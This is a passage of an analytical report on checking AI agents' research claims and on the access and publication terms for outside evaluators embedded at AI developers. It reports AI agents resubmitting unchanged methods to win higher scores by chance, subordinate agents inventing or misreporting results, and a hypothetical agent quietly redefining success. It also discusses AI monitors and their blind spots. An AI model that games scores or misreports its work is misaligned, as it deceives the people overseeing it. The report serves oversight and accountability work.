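A reviewer who reruns the scoring program on the stored answers will count 157 false ones, as reported. If she retrains the model with the same seed and software, she may well get 15.7 per cent again. A certificate like cascad's would be accurate even though the claim is wrong.

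Reanalysing the winning run doesn't help much either. In a standard test, a gap as large as the one between 200 false answers and 157 would arise by chance about 1 time in 80. That would be fairly good evidence from a single attempt, but the agent made 40. If the record includes the other 39 scores, the reviewer can see the problem in minutes. The average of all 40 is about 20 per cent, and the winning score is about what you would expect from the luckiest of 40 useless attempts.

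She could also repeat the experiment. Suppose she trains the model with five new seeds and gets 19.1, 21.8, 18.2, 22.3 and 19.6 per cent. The average is 20.2, so the gain disappears. If each run takes 24,576 accelerator-hours at $3 an hour, as in the earlier example, the five runs cost about $369,000, and she could have learned the same thing from the list of scores.

Testing the winning model on new questions takes fewer resources, but the result is harder to interpret. The lucky seed may have produced a model that really is a little better than the others, in which case part of the gain will show up again on the new questions. That would support a claim about this one model but not the claim about the method, because anyone else who used the method would start with a new seed.

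### Rejected despite working code

AI agents can now write code that runs and still reach conclusions that don't follow from it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for accelerators. The original human authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

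The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code for reproducing their results. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect that the data reaching a certain kind of model had changed since the model was trained. The agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that signals inside the model gave no advantage. The reviewer called the step from the abandoned approaches to that conclusion "a huge leap". The other paper, about the personalities that language models adopt, relied on traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand and on a measure that its reviewer thought might be circular.

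A rerun would have found none of these faults, though reanalysis might have caught the circular measure. To challenge the first paper, a reviewer would need to know which other approaches were worth trying. The original authors knew that because they had spent months on the question, but an outside reviewer of a developer's research would often lack that experience.

AI reviewers helped less than they might have. The agents sent their drafts to several, and one that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting some early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the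 AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The logs fared better under review than the papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempt to deceive. They found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Another run on one of the questions, using a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

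### Agents with a score to improve

Agents do better when they have a numerical score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Two of the three researchers work at or with Anthropic, whose model powered the agents. Five agents at a time worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one accelerator, checked the score and tried again.

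The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model passed 40 per cent of a test before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each behaviour and had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is the *n*th root of the *n* shares multiplied together. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving scores only on the easy tests.

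In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected any method where the two differed in substance. These rules would have stopped the agent in the earlier example from quietly redefining success.

The researchers ran the other checks after training. The highest-scoring method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers repeated the experiment with selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also tested the claim another way, using simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and the gains mostly persisted there too.

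They also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours that the humans worked on. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The researchers who ran the comparison say that picking the best of so many biases the agents' figure upwards, as with the 40 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were useless, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. The agents' methods did well on tests that weren't used to choose them, so luck can't explain the whole result, but the margin over the humans is less certain.

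A reader can reanalyse one part of the study from its published figures. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. All ten reported methods passed, but the instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop on its own was small enough to be chance. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, the probability of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. The cases aren't fully independent because they involve only five starting models, but even five falls out of five would have a probability of only 1 in 32, so the methods probably do some harm. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

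After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full records. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour. The true number of cheating methods may be higher, since the monitor was the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots.

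### Choosing what to check

The agents produced more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues had the agents write the short papers. The main shortage was of people. Training all 1,601 methods for 30 minutes each would take about 800 hours on one accelerator and cost about $2,400 at $3 an hour. A person who spent 30 minutes on each paper and its code would also need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues say that grading a paper in depth takes an expert days.

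A developer could therefore have machines rerun nearly everything that takes little compute to rerun. The reviewers would still have to choose which experiments to examine themselves.

Suppose a developer's agents complete 1,000 experiments in a year and the reviewers have time to check 50. Twenty of the 1,000 support a public claim or a decision to release a model. One experiment in ten has a serious fault, and the reviewers recognise every fault in the experiments they check.

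| | 50 at random | The 50 most important | The 20 key experiments and 30 others at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key experiments checked | 1 on average | 20 | 20 |
| Faults found | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| What the reviewers learn about the rest | If 5 of 50 are faulty, the overall rate is probably 3 to 22 per cent | Very little | If 3 of the 30 are faulty, the rate among the others is probably 2 to 27 per cent |

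Random selection gives an unbiased estimate of how reliable the agents' work is, but it would probably miss a particular claim that customers rely on. Choosing by importance covers those claims but is predictable. A developer could take more care over the experiments it expected reviewers to read, or describe an awkward one as minor so that they skip it. Combining the two methods takes the same effort and gives a slightly less precise estimate, which seems acceptable. Someone outside the developer should choose the random sample.

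An experiment is also more important when other research builds on it. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could read and extend each other's code, so a bug in an early method could spread to dozens of later ones. Reviewers could prioritize any experiment whose code or results many others reuse, even if nobody has made a public claim about it.

### Proofs that anyone can check

OpenAI gave mathematicians a similar problem of volume on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving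 problems*.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

OpenAI also wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This gives those proofs an advantage over any experiment, because anyone with the file can run the check on their own machine. They don't need the model, its prompts, a secure room or any trust in OpenAI.

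A valid proof stays valid however many bad ones the model wrote first. OpenAI set the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By contrast, picking the best of 40 noisy training runs can itself create a false result.

A reader of a Lean proof still has to confirm that the file contains no steps marked as unproven. Quartz (2026) reported that an earlier set of ten OpenAI proofs had none. The reader must also check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, a paper might claim to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but its Lean file might define "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. The formal statement would then be trivial, since 4 is 1 + 3 and 6 is 1 + 5, and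 Lean would accept the proof.

Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, and only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Cornell University mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first, which would have let specialists start by judging which results mattered. Some of the writing made that difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper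 on one of his favourite problems.

A correct proof doesn't confirm claims about the model that produced it. OpenAI said that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. To check that figure, or how much help people gave, a reviewer would need the prompts, the computing logs and the failed attempts, as with any other AI experiment. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing and the number of problems it had tried, but IBTimes Australia reported that the company released neither the prompts nor the model's name.

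## Who decides on access and release

OpenAI holds the prompts and computing logs that a mathematician would need to check its account of the 722 manuscripts. It would also decide whether she could see them, and it might have a say in what she published. ONS has similar powers over the economist studying research spending, but it has less at stake in her findings.

### Judging one's own case

The Five Safes is a tool for self-assessment, and it doesn't address the difference between a statistical agency and an AI developer. Bailie and Gong add that it leaves out the agency's legal authority and public standing. An agency can assume both because a legislature has assigned its role and can hold it accountable. A developer has no such mandate, yet it would choose the reviewer, supply her evidence and decide whether her conclusions about its own work could be released.

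A developer could tilt the result without hiding anything. Suppose three in ten of its claims are wrong, and five honest reviewers are available. None of them ever faults a sound claim, but they catch 90, 80, 70, 50 and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If somebody picks the reviewer by lot, a claim that passes has about a 13 per cent chance of being wrong. If the developer always picks the most lenient reviewer, who misses 70 per cent of the wrong claims, the chance is higher:

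(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 23 per cent

Readers would see the same favourable report in both cases.

A reasonable reply is that agencies have interests too. The US Census Bureau, for example, admits researchers only if their work benefits its own programmes. A developer also usually knows best what is dangerous to release. An outsider may not realise that a harmless-looking phrase reveals a training method, or may fail to protect what she has seen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

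That is a good argument for letting the developer point out its secrets, but not for letting it make the final decision about them. In a lawsuit, a company can tell the judge that a document contains trade secrets, but the judge decides how to handle the document.

Official statistics offer a precedent for separating the body that supplies records from the body that runs access to them. Bailie and Gong note that agencies often get records from other parts of government, which makes the agency an intermediary rather than the original source. The source may still keep some influence, as the British tax authority did over the project on business growth. A developer could hand its records to a separate custodian in the same way.

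### Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 election

The closest test with a company's own data began in 2020, when Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other members. Meta covered the research costs but didn't pay the academics.

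The two sides divided the work:

- The academics had the final say over the wording of the papers, and the teams registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before they saw results.
- Meta's staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses on it.
- Meta could object to material in a paper on privacy or legal grounds, but it couldn't block a paper because it disliked the findings.

These are better terms than many evaluators of AI models have had. In *Independence by permission* (2023), the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he advised against using the project as a model, because the academics were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed. They relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, which made it hard to request data they didn't know about.

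A later dispute shows how much that can matter. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023), one of the first papers, compared people who had the usual feed, ranked by Meta's software, with people who saw the newest posts first. The experiment ran for three months from late September 2020. The chronological feed showed people more material from untrustworthy sources but had no detectable effect on how polarised they were.

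Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the comparison group had not used Meta's normal feed. Around the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes that, the researchers estimated, reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news by about a quarter. Meta answered that it had announced these changes publicly at the time.

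Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 6 per cent of the chronological feed and 4 per cent of the ranked one. If Meta's changes cut the ranked feed's share to 3 per cent, the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 3, and ranking looks 50 per cent more effective than it normally is, even if nobody has falsified any data.

Meta's answer addresses the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't show how the feed would have performed in an ordinary month. The academics controlled their questions and their text, but the doubt arose because Meta changed its system during the study. A reviewer at an AI developer would need a dated log of every change to the models and software in an experiment, including changes other teams made for other reasons.

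### Promises in September, bargaining in October

AI companies have since offered to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer much as employees do, with continuing access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made such evaluators the first step of a plan to slow the pace of AI development, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

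Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

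Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and that it normally redacted only confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, what the evaluator can publish depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

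Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Fear of losing access can influence evaluators even when nobody threatens them. METR and Redwood Research said they had worried that their report on the Hugging Face attack might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. ONS researchers have no comparable worry, because the firms in their data don't decide whether they keep their access.

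### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
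2. They receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
3. They get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those at the second level.

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom afterwards. This is a sensible way to limit leaks by newcomers, but an evaluator has to satisfy Anthropic before it can publish without Anthropic's approval. Basing promotion to a higher level on security alone, with written reasons for any refusal, would reduce the pressure to satisfy Anthropic.

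METR can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and it usually can't see the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies might leak the architecture, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR staff who have other projects with Anthropic work separately from the METR team and can't see its work.

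Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that a cut went too far without revealing what it removed.

METR's finances also help, because Anthropic could end the group's access but not its income. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, and METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

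The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. This choice is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own rules, which say that an evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may still be candid, but Accenture has a large stake in its relationship with Anthropic.

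Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because outsiders can't see the risks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers over it.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI signed up four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). Their terms differ, but all are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

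Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. In September, the group argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that useful outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted access limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI.

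OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports. The promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept it, because an unfavourable log can also contain a trade secret.

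Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's safety tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more material. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

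| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| What the company can keep back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything outside the approved access |
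| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence published | Own report; redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The Five Safes framework wouldn't show this difference between the two groups' roles because, as Bailie and Gong point out, it doesn't cover who receives a finding. A public report and a private memo can therefore look alike under the framework.

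#### What an employee says over lunch

Apollo's researchers can talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. The researchers can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the software monitoring OpenAI's agents was switched off for a week in May. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs, but if May falls outside the agreed period, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

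The rule has a good purpose, because the engineer might be wrong. But it would work better if a request for confirmation automatically gave Apollo access to the relevant logs. As it stands, the engineer also has to consider whether OpenAI will guess who talked.

#### Results that stay inside

Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will see at least one such model. A reviewer working under these terms couldn't publish a check of OpenAI's computing figures for the 722 manuscripts until the company released the model that wrote them. A developer has a fair case for keeping an unannounced model secret, but a much weaker one after advertising what the model can do.

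The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. Disputes about access and redactions go first to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee, which is the last level of appeal. The committee can require the company to reduce risks, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. This makes it a better judge than the team whose work is under review. But it belongs to the board of OpenAI's parent, so Transluce has nobody outside OpenAI to appeal to.

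#### Reactions to the pilots

The main complaint about the pilot was that OpenAI had promised more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had described. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Those messages could be the best evidence of why an agent's scoring rule changed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

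Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is a voluntary agreement that AI executives signed with President Trump in September. It calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to carry it out, so it is much easier to fulfill than Altman's pledge.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what it covered. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Its conclusion is too sweeping for Apollo and Transluce, who can publish their own judgements and say where OpenAI stopped them. The magazine is right that OpenAI sets different terms for each group, which will make their reports hard to compare.

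None of the four had published results from the pilots by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI's incentives may also have worsened. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor's report could become evidence in such a case, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to read the drafts closely.

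### Custodians outside the company

Other bodies could take over some or all of these decisions. The University of Michigan's social science archive, ICPSR, already holds de-identified data from the Meta studies and vets applications from researchers who want to use them. Checking the published findings is a permitted purpose, so a sceptic can apply without Meta's approval.

An archive could hold the transcripts, code and logs of an AI experiment in the same way, but it could offer only what the developer deposits. It would also need staff who could recognise a training secret. Few developers would let it hold the weights of an advanced model.

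#### A regulator that vets researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives the decision on access to a public authority. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants to study a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content, can apply through the regulator in her own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

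The researcher has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. She must also make her results available free of charge. If the regulator approves her, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so on only two grounds:

- It doesn't have access to the data.
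- Providing the data would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

The platform also has to propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides whether the alternative is good enough. This is the feature most worth copying. A developer that refused to hand over an agent's messages because they contained training settings would have to offer a substitute, such as the same messages with labels in place of the settings.

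Researchers have been able to use this route since 29 October 2025. The regulator can take up to 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on an application, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. The route also needs enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers. Platforms that resist sharing public data will probably resist sharing confidential records even more.

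Article 40 covers research into the risks of large platforms, so a reviewer couldn't simply use it to check a laboratory's claim about a training method. Lawmakers would have to write a similar rule for AI research.

#### A government institute

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test companies' models. They have staff with security clearance, and because they are publicly funded, they don't need developers' fees. But their access has rested on agreements that OpenAI described as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so a company that disliked an institute's findings could decline to renew. Governments also have their own interests. A government courting AI investment might prefer to settle a problem quietly, while one in a dispute with a company might exaggerate it.

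#### An auditor with legal powers

Company auditors have a stronger right of access. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can see the company's books at any time and require its employees to answer questions. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a misleading answer commits an offence. The shareholders normally appoint the auditor, and the directors can't rewrite the auditor's opinion. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on outside auditors, but for AI developers.

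Legal powers don't remove financial conflicts of interest. The critics cited by Tom's Hardware compare private AI evaluators to accounting firms and want state regulation instead. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work there, and Enron collapsed the following year. An audit law for AI could require a regulator to assign the auditor and forbid the auditor's parent company from selling the developer anything else.

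The custodians compare as follows. The entries for the government institute assume a voluntary agreement, and those for the auditor follow British company law.

| Custodian | Who approves the reviewer | Who holds the records | Who clears the report | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Transluce's terms) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce writes it; OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of its parent's board |
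| University archive | The archive | The archive | The archive checks for confidential data | The archive, unless its agreement names somebody else |
| Regulator (Article 40) | The regulator | The platform, or a secure facility | The researcher, within the rules on confidentiality | The regulator decides objections; courts can review its decisions |
| Government institute | The institute picks its staff; the developer agrees to let them in | Mostly the developer | Whoever the agreement names | Usually nobody outside the agreement |
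| Statutory auditor | The shareholders | The company | The auditor | Courts, with a regulator overseeing the auditor |

The differences are clearest when someone denies a request. For example, a reviewer suspects that an agent stopped counting refusals as failures after it saw a bad score, so she asks for the agent's messages. The developer replies that they are a trade secret.

Under Transluce's terms, she could complain to executives and then to the committee. If she lost, she could tell readers what the developer had refused and how that affected her conclusions. A regulator with Article 40's powers could order the developer to supply the messages, or a version without the secrets. An archive would already have the messages if the developer had deposited the full record, but could do nothing if it hadn't. A government institute could privately urge the developer to supply them, but couldn't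 require it to under a voluntary agreement.

An auditor could demand the messages by law. If she still didn't get them, she could issue a qualified opinion, stating that she lacked the evidence to approve part of the accounts. Investors and lenders take that seriously, so companies usually hand over the documents. A developer that has only promised access faces no such penalty unless its customers start to treat an incomplete review like an unfavourable one.
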